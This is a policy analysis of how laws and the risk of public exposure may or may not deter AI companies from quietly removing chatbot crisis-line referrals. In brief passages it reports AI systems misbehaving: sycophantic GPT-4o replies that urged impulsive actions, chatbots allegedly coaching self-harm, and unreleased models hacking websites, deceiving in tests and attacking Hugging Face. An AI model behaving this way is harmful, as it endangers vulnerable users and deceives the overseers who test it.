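The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public may learn of a weakened safeguard a month after the change. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification".

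Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The report covers details such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Each of these developers explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a report. Editing a chat app's system prompt doesn't alter the model's weights, so it probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification. Even if it did, the report would not have to mention crisis referrals.

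The definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the harm this kind of chatbot could do to its users. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. If 60 people died by suicide after separate conversations with a chatbot, their deaths would not meet the definition.

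SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers from making them about compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

The first public dispute under the law showed how a framework's meaning can shift without a formal amendment. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified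 the intent in the model's safety report.

OpenAI was required to publish a revised framework and justify the change within 30 days only if that clarification was a material modification, rather than an explanation of what the framework had always meant. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said he did not find the original wording ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

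New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties starting January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final amendment to March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will have to republish their frameworks, with a justification, after "material" changes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

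New York's law could become more demanding than California's through regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules, which might define "material." Congress could also override both laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but preempt state AI laws.

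### Records that go to Brussels

The European Union's AI Act requires more detailed records, but the public sees few of them. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They must also keep information ready for businesses that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with SB 53, under which developers post their reports online. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

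Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission received in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Providers that sign the transparency chapter promise to update their documentation when relevant facts change, including for new versions of the same model, and to keep old editions for ten years after the model's release. A business building on the model can request the parts of the documentation meant for it and should normally get them within 14 days, but journalists have no such right. The standard form covers architecture, training and acceptable uses, among other things, but not how often the model names a crisis line.

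The safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Signatories give the AI Office a report on each one and must update it if a change materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. For a planned change, they must finish the update before releasing the changed model, and they should send it to the AI Office within five business days of finishing it. The public gets summaries only where they are necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks.

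Whether the safety chapter covers crisis referrals is debatable. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also requires signatories to look for others, including risks to public health. Removing crisis referrals from an app with hundreds of millions of users could plausibly affect public health. But the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a provider could reply that removing the referrals has nothing to do with capabilities.

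Providers of these models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Signatories promise an initial report within ten days of learning that their model was involved in a death. The AI Office then learns of the harm, but not necessarily of the change that preceded it.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require fixes and restrict the model's sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Providers can also be fined for supplying misleading documents.

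An older EU law, the 2019 directive on digital content and services, may be more useful to chatbot users. If a company changes an ongoing consumer service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed, the contract must give a valid reason for the change and the company must clearly inform the consumer. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must give notice reasonably in advance, and the consumer can cancel. The directive also covers many services that users get free in exchange for personal data. National courts would have to decide whether losing crisis referrals is more than a minor harm for a user who has never needed one.

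### The California law that names crisis referrals

The California Legislature's *CA SB243* prohibits an operator from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, likewise said the protocol "must include" the referral.

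The referral duty applies to users of any age. Removing the referrals would break the law even if the operator announced it, which is not true of any of the laws discussed so far. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that individuals injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 in damages, an order to stop the violation, and attorney's fees.

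It is less clear which chatbots count. The legislature defined a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excluded, among others, bots used only for customer service or for productivity tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini seem to fit the definition, since they can hold personal conversations and many people use them that way. A provider could argue that it sells a general assistant, not a companion, but the definition depends largely on what the system can do.

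SB 1119, a children's safety bill that would amend the same section, passed the Assembly on August 31, 2026 and returned to the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Anyone relying on SB 243 may need to check for later amendments.

### When a safety statement stops being true

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It treats statements and omissions as deceptive if they are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. It presumes that claims about health and safety affect consumers' choices.

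A provider can make an accurate statement false by changing its product. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT refers people in the United States who express suicidal intent to 988, the national crisis line. If a provider made the same statement on a help page and then removed the referrals without editing the page, every later visitor would read something false. A dated news post is easier to defend, because the company can say it described the product at the time. Investigators should therefore archive help pages and app store descriptions again after a change, to show that the company was still making the claim.

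The FTC would have a harder time challenging a company that removed crisis referrals without disclosing it if the company had never promised them. The agency would have to show that other statements, such as a general claim to protect vulnerable users, created a false impression. It could also argue that the removal was unfair, which requires showing substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. Users can hardly avoid harm from a change they don't know about, but proving the harm would take clinical evidence.

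The closest precedents concern privacy. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow new uses of customers' data could be unfair or deceptive. The agency had brought such a case in 2004 against Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics. Gateway had promised not to share customers' data, started renting it out, and then revised its privacy policy without telling them. It gave up about $4,600, its earnings from the rentals. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates a settlement order.

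California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 10,000 Californians who relied on a false help page as one violation, the maximum would be $25 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

### The federal inquiry and the state suits of 2026

On October 14, 2026, the FTC demanded that Anthropic and OpenAI hand over marketing materials, privacy policies, and records of security incidents and safeguards (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Comparing the safeguard records with the marketing could show whether a company kept advertising a protection after weakening it. But Curi links the inquiry to incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, not to changes in how chatbots treat people in distress.

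Twelve days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Sworn testimony could establish what managers knew before a change, which no outside test can. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

On the same day as the first FTC demands, Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer-protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleged that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI said that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. Florida had sued in June, alleging that the company concealed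 serious risks and suppressed internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

To win a deception claim against OpenAI, a state must show that the company's statements were misleading, but not that ChatGPT changed. The Raine family took on a harder task by arguing that OpenAI deliberately withdrew protections. Evidence of a change could still help a state show when a statement became false and whether the company knew.

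A subpoena also doesn't guarantee quick access to internal records. California sued OpenAI in November over a cyberattack by experimental AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

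These cases could be expensive. Levy notes that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion to settle claims from nearly every state over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. That dispute concerned years of alleged harm to children, so the settlement is a poor basis for estimating what a company would pay over one deleted instruction.

### Crisis referrals disappear on a Tuesday

Suppose that on December 8, 2026, a large provider deletes the instruction that makes its chat app refer adults in crisis to a hotline, and does not disclose the change. The app still refers teenagers, and the provider's model and safety framework stay the same.

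| Law | What the provider would have to disclose | Deadline | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nothing, because neither the framework nor the model has changed | None | None |
| RAISE Act | Nothing; the law is not yet in force, and would probably not cover the change if it were | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Probably nothing to the public; a report to the AI Office if the change materially affects a systemic risk | Report finished before release, then sent within five business days | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
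| EU digital content directive | Possibly a notice to consumers | Reasonably in advance, if the harm is more than minor | Consumers may cancel; national penalties vary |
| SB 243 | An accurate description of its protocol, but disclosure would not make the removal legal | No set deadline for announcing a change | At least $1,000 in damages to an injured person who sues, plus legal fees |
| FTC and state consumer law | A correction to any statement that the change makes misleading | Before the change takes effect | A federal order; state penalties, such as up to $2,500 per violation in California |

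If the provider had instead removed the referrals by retraining the model, SB 53 might have required a transparency report, provided the company considered the modification substantial. The company could still have complied by publishing the new model's release date, uses and catastrophic risk assessments, without mentioning suicide.

From July 1, 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and to publish the data, according to the Daily Journal. But if the app had been referring adults at a steady daily rate, stopping for the last 24 days of 2026 would lower that year's adult total by only 6.6%, which growth in the number of users could hide. The first count to cover a full year without adult referrals would be for 2027, and the company would not have to report it until 2028.

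## Whether the risk of exposure deters a quiet reversal

Most of these laws do not require a company to give the public an explanation if it deletes its app's crisis referrals. A company might still keep the referrals if it expected outsiders to notice the deletion and penalize it in other ways. The strength of this deterrent depends on how much the company would gain from the deletion, how soon outsiders would notice it, and how much exposure would hurt the company.

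### A simple model

Suppose a quiet reversal earns a company *b* dollars a day, and outsiders have the same chance, *h*, of exposing it on each day it lasts. It then stays hidden for 1/*h* days on average. Exposure costs the company *L*, counting lost customers, legal bills and staff time. If exposure also forces the company to undo the change, the company earns *b*/*h* on average before it pays *L*. The reversal is a bad bet only if

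$$hL > b$$

A reversal might be worth $100,000 a day to a company, roughly what 150,000 subscribers pay at $20 a month. To deter the company, exposure would have to cost it more than $3 million if outsiders need 30 days on average to expose the reversal, and more than $50 million if they need 500 days.

Often nothing forces the company to undo the change. Suppose it plans to keep the change for *T* days whatever outsiders find. The reversal then earns *bT*, and the company pays *L* only if exposure comes within that time, so deterrence requires

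$$L\,(1-e^{-hT}) > bT$$

| Average time to exposure | Loss needed if exposure ends the reversal | Loss needed if the company keeps it for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $3 million | $110 million |
| 500 days | $50 million | $123 million |

Faster detection helps a great deal when exposure ends the reversal, because the company has less time to profit from it. When the company can withstand the bad publicity and keep the change in place, finding it 470 days sooner lowers the loss needed to deter the company by only about a tenth.

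The deterrence model applies only to a company that knows it is reversing a protection. A company that adds a brevity instruction without checking how it affects crisis replies isn't weighing *b* against *L*, though fear of exposure might lead it to check next time. Once it has checked, it can exempt crisis replies and keep the brevity everywhere else, so it would probably gain very little by letting the instruction affect crisis replies too. Deterrence is harder when the protection itself puts users off.

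### What a reversal earns and what exposure costs

Nobody outside the companies seems to have measured *b* for a protective behavior, but there is reason to think it can be positive. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI. Pataranutaporn thinks that dropping medical disclaimers increases usage because people worry less about false advice. This is an informed opinion that usage data could test.

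OpenAI's account of the flattery episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more direct evidence. The company wrote that the few users who tried the April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its launch seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update. It later concluded that the update had validated people's doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. A company that relies on such trials can choose a less protective model without anyone intending to.

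The loss from exposure is even harder to estimate. After the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers, but it did not say what this cost. Fines are easier to quantify. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million for one violation, which would deter a reversal worth $100,000 a day only if outsiders exposed it within ten days on average. The law would probably not apply anyway. European fines can reach hundreds of millions of euros, but a 1% chance of a €300 million fine is an expected loss of only €3 million.

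Most of *L* must therefore come from customers, staff and investors, and it must vary with the company's circumstances. In June 2026, Anthropic apologized within about a day for secretly weakening some answers from its model Fable 5. The company had confidentially filed paperwork for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*), so bad publicity may have been unusually expensive that week.

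### How long detection has taken

The cases described so far give a rough idea of *h*. The lags below run from when a change went live to when somebody publicly documented it.

| Change | Type | Lag | Who found it | Company's response | Behavior restored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort in Claude Code, March 2026 | Announced | None | Anthropic announced it | Gave way to complaints | Yes, after 34 days |
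| Grok's "white genocide" replies, May 2025 | Undisclosed prompt edit | Hours | Users | Blamed an unauthorized edit | Yes |
| Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research, June 2026 | Published, but invisible in use | Hours | Readers of the system card | Apologized | Notices added, limits kept |
| Paragraph on dependency cut from Claude's prompt, September 2026 | Published | 1 day | Willison | No explanation with the new text | Not in that prompt |
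| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Undisclosed retraining | About 3 days | Users and OpenAI | Rolled back, published an account | Yes |
| Length limit in Claude Code, April 2026 | Undisclosed prompt edit | 7 days | Anthropic's own tests | Published a postmortem | Yes, after 4 days |
| GPT-4o users switched to other models, September 2025 | Announced in advance, no notice in the chat | Under 4 weeks | Users | Explained the switching | No; it was meant to add protection |
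| Lost reasoning in Claude Code, March 2026 | Undisclosed fault | 28 days | Users saw symptoms, Anthropic found the cause | Published a postmortem | Yes, after 15 days |
| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, August 2025 | Undisclosed fault | Probably over 3 weeks | Users and Anthropic | Published a postmortem | Yes |
| More refusals by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, August–September 2025 | Suspected, undisclosed | 1 to 2 months | Dai and colleagues | None known | GPT-5's returned to normal within a week |
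| Fewer hotline referrals for 13-year-olds, August 2026 | Undisclosed effect of an announced launch | 6 to 10 weeks | Common Sense Media | Disputed the finding | Unknown |
| Fewer GPT-4o disclaimers on mammograms, August 2024 | Undisclosed difference between API versions | About 11 months | Sharma and colleagues | Declined to say whether it was deliberate | No; the next version gave none |
| New suicide guidance in OpenAI's Model Spec, May 2024 | Published | 532 days | The Raine family's lawyers | Denied responsibility for the death | Disputed whether protection fell |
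| Grok told to ignore sources critical of Musk, February 2025 | Undisclosed prompt edit | Unknown | Users | Blamed an employee | Yes |

Users quickly notice a chatbot doing something strange. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users caught Grok's off-topic claims about South Africa. A missing safety message does not attract the same attention. In the two cases where testers measured safety messages becoming rarer, the lags were at least six weeks and about 11 months. Even the shorter lag depended on luck, because Common Sense Media happened to test ChatGPT in the month before the launch.

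If a reversal were worth $100,000 a day until it was exposed, and exposure took 11 months, the resulting loss would have to be about $33 million to deter it. Regular testing could lower that figure. A group that tested the app every month, with an 80% chance of catching the reversal each time, would catch it after about 22 days on average. If the group took another month to confirm and publish the result, the necessary loss would be about $5 million.

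The table almost certainly makes detection look faster than it is, because it leaves out every change that nobody has found. Suppose that 100 quiet reversals went live a year ago, and that outsiders need 500 days on average to expose one. By now they would have exposed about 52, after an average of 160 days. Anyone who calculated the average lag from those 52 alone would think detection was three times as fast as it was. Some protections may also disappear in languages or situations that no outsider ever tests.

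### Evidence that exposure changes what companies do

In half of the cases in the table, the company restored the old behavior, sometimes within days. This shows that exposure can end a change. It is weaker evidence that the risk of exposure deters companies, because every change in the table happened despite that risk, and several were accidents that no threat could have prevented.

Companies taking more care before a release would be better evidence of deterrence. After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials went well. Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Neither company has shown outsiders a release that it held back because of its promise.

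The best measured example of companies responding to public criticism comes from facial analysis software. In early 2018, an audit called Gender Shades found that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women much more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three products that August. All three companies had released new versions within seven months. The products' error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall.

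Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the original audit had not named. Amazon's software misjudged 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misjudged 22.5%. The contrast with the three named companies suggests that their improvement came partly from public criticism and not only from better technology that everyone had. It isn't conclusive, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier to see whether they were improving too.

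By the time of *Saving Face* (2020), Amazon had also released an update following its bad results. On a new set of photographs, its accuracy at classifying gender differed by 0.5 percentage points between the groups it judged best and worst, compared with 19.1 points for Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had covered. But Amazon and Microsoft still had large gaps on other tasks, and the researchers suggested that audits may lead companies to fix only what auditors publicly test. A chatbot provider could likewise restore hotline numbers in replies about depression while still giving none in replies about eating disorders, where Common Sense Media found none in either round of testing.

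The comparison with Gender Shades is also optimistic because the companies gave up nothing by fixing their software. Judging faces more accurately made it a better product. A company that removed a protection because users found it annoying would lose *b* every day after restoring it. Dai and colleagues cite a less encouraging precedent, in which repeated investigations of Facebook's housing ads kept finding violations of anti-discrimination law.

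### Where exposure has had little effect

Nearly all the changes that companies undid had annoyed paying customers or embarrassed the company in front of a large audience. Programmers complained about Claude Code because it was wasting their working hours. By contrast, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have restored the safety messages that testers found missing.

Users who don't know that a crisis number is missing can't report it or cancel a subscription over it, which makes exposure both less likely and less damaging to the company. Journalists could still expose the change, but they would have to interest other people in a loss that the victims hadn't noticed. Coverage of the Raine case showed that this is possible, but in that case a boy had died and his parents had records of his conversations.

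Companies can also satisfy critics without becoming easier to check. After the South Africa incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Outsiders could check only the published prompts, and xAI appears to have stopped updating them six months later.

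A provider can make its published text less informative without taking it down. According to Willison, Claude's rules for ending abusive conversations have moved from the published prompt into a block of text that Anthropic does not publish. There is no evidence that the company was trying to avoid scrutiny, and grouping instructions by feature is a sensible way to build a prompt. But if Anthropic changed these rules now, Willison's archive would not show it.

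### Ending the secrecy but keeping the change

After exposure, a company can stop hiding a change but keep the change itself, as happened with Fable 5's hidden limits. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credits Jonathon Ready with pointing out the passage about these limits in a 319-page system card. Anthropic's methods for weakening answers about AI development included modifying the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity, and it expected them to affect fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

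Within hours, researchers who rarely agree with each other were objecting to the policy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it supported the view that AI companies exaggerate risks to justify monopolistic behavior. According to Willison, the outcome was that Anthropic would still block these requests, but would visibly pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8, and give API customers a reason. He welcomed the notices but said dropping the restriction would have been much better.

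The notices helped AI developers, since someone who knows that Fable's help is being limited can use another model. Announcing the removal of crisis referrals would do less for the people who need them, because a suicidal user is unlikely to have read the release notes and wouldn't get the crisis line number either way. The announcement would mainly help parents, clinicians and regulators, who could object or warn others.

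In the model, secrecy is also easier to deter than the reversal itself. Suppose a company wants to keep a reversal in place for three years, announcing it would cost $20 million, and outsiders would need 500 days on average to expose it. They would have an 89% chance of exposing it within the three years, so the company does better to announce the change if exposure would cost more than about $22.5 million. But it will still go ahead with the reversal, because the reversal earns about $110 million and announcing it costs only $20 million.

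Critics who want companies to be honest need to treat a company caught hiding an unpopular change clearly more harshly than one that announces it. If they treat both equally harshly, the next company has a reason to hide its change and hope not to be caught.

### What it costs to announce a retreat

Companies seldom announce that they are removing a protective behavior, so the closest evidence comes from safety pledges, though these cover the company's conduct, not the model's replies. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to stop training or releasing models if it could not keep their catastrophic risks acceptably low. It dropped the pledge on February 24, 2026.

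Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its tests could not establish whether a model had become dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. In biology, for instance, laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Second, governments had been slow to act and had turned their attention to competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that described one level of protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

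Competition was also part of the explanation. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

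Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. A footnote in the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was racing ahead without equivalent ones, so Anthropic could have kept the pledge on paper and used this exception later. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the company dropping the pledge, but they think dropping it openly was better than keeping one the company would not follow.

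In return, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also promised a list of safety goals that it would grade itself on but did not consider binding. Williams and Freund point out that this still leaves the company largely evaluating itself.

The visible harm to Anthropic was a loss of trust. Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely considered its commitments broken, and that some now thought no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was "open for business". If Khlaaf is right, some customers or investors may have liked the announcement, and on balance it could have done Anthropic almost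 no harm or even helped it.

Despite the criticism, Anthropic had not restored its commitment to pause by the end of May. Its public log of the policy lists three more revisions by then (Anthropic, 2026). One clarified that the company remained free to pause if it saw fit. Another let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports.

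Other companies made similar retreats. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse its change. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reported that some of the newer policies make a pause depend on what competitors do. The companies' overall grades barely changed in the institute's scorecard.

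| Company that weakened its pledge | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |

Each grade combines 37 indicators, so improvements elsewhere may have offset the weaker pledges. Still, these reviewers were more likely than most to penalize a retreat. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the panel included several prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. If even they deducted so little for weaker pledges, a company has little to fear from ordinary customers over a change of this kind.

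Announcing the removal of crisis referrals would probably hurt a company much more than announcing the end of a pledge to pause. Such a pledge concerns hypothetical future models, and few users have ever read one. Anybody can understand the headline "Chatbot will stop giving suicidal users a hotline number", and in California the announcement could also be an admission of breaking the law. A company that wanted to remove referrals would therefore have a stronger motive to hide the change than Anthropic had in February 2026.

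A company could also publish the change where few people would look. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, it changed a footnote so that its stricter security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders in general, and called the revision minor. It first put the standard's safeguards into effect that same month. Both changes were in the public log, and Anthropic supplied a marked-up comparison for the footnote. For the complete rewrite in which it dropped the pledge, it supplied a long explanation but no marked-up comparison.

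### Whether scrutiny punishes openness

Critics could attack Fable 5's hidden limits so quickly only because Anthropic had described them. Without that description, outsiders would have had to notice weakened answers to about one request in 3,300. Other companies could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would have faced less criticism if it had said nothing. Similarly, outsiders could see that Anthropic had cut a paragraph on dependency from Claude's prompt only because it publishes the prompt. If OpenAI or Google deleted a similar paragraph, outsiders would have no published prompt to check. Consumer law gives companies another reason to say little, since a company that has never promised a protection is harder to sue for removing it.

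So far, though, scrutiny does not seem to have made Anthropic more secretive. Less than three months after the outcry over Fable 5, it published the prompt for Fable 5.1, and it has left its older prompts online for comparison. The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for publishing its prompts and gave it a B+ for information sharing, the highest grade any company received in any category.

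The institute's survey offers some further evidence. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part for the first time. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest at first and that the survey was now influencing internal discussions. Tegmark has an obvious incentive to say so, and participation had not grown by July 2026, when five of nine companies answered. The four that didn't were Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which scored above D−. Companies that expect a bad grade may see no point in taking part, although not answering may also have lowered their grades. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights.

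xAI looks like the clearest case of a company that published, suffered for it and stopped. But its last known update came two months before reporters quoted its published rules on sexual images, and simple neglect may explain why it stopped.

Companies that don't already publish their prompts still have little incentive to start. OpenAI earned a B− for information sharing without publishing ChatGPT's prompt. Testers can reduce the advantage of not publishing by sending the same crisis messages to every major chatbot and counting the hotline numbers in the replies, which they can do without seeing any prompts.
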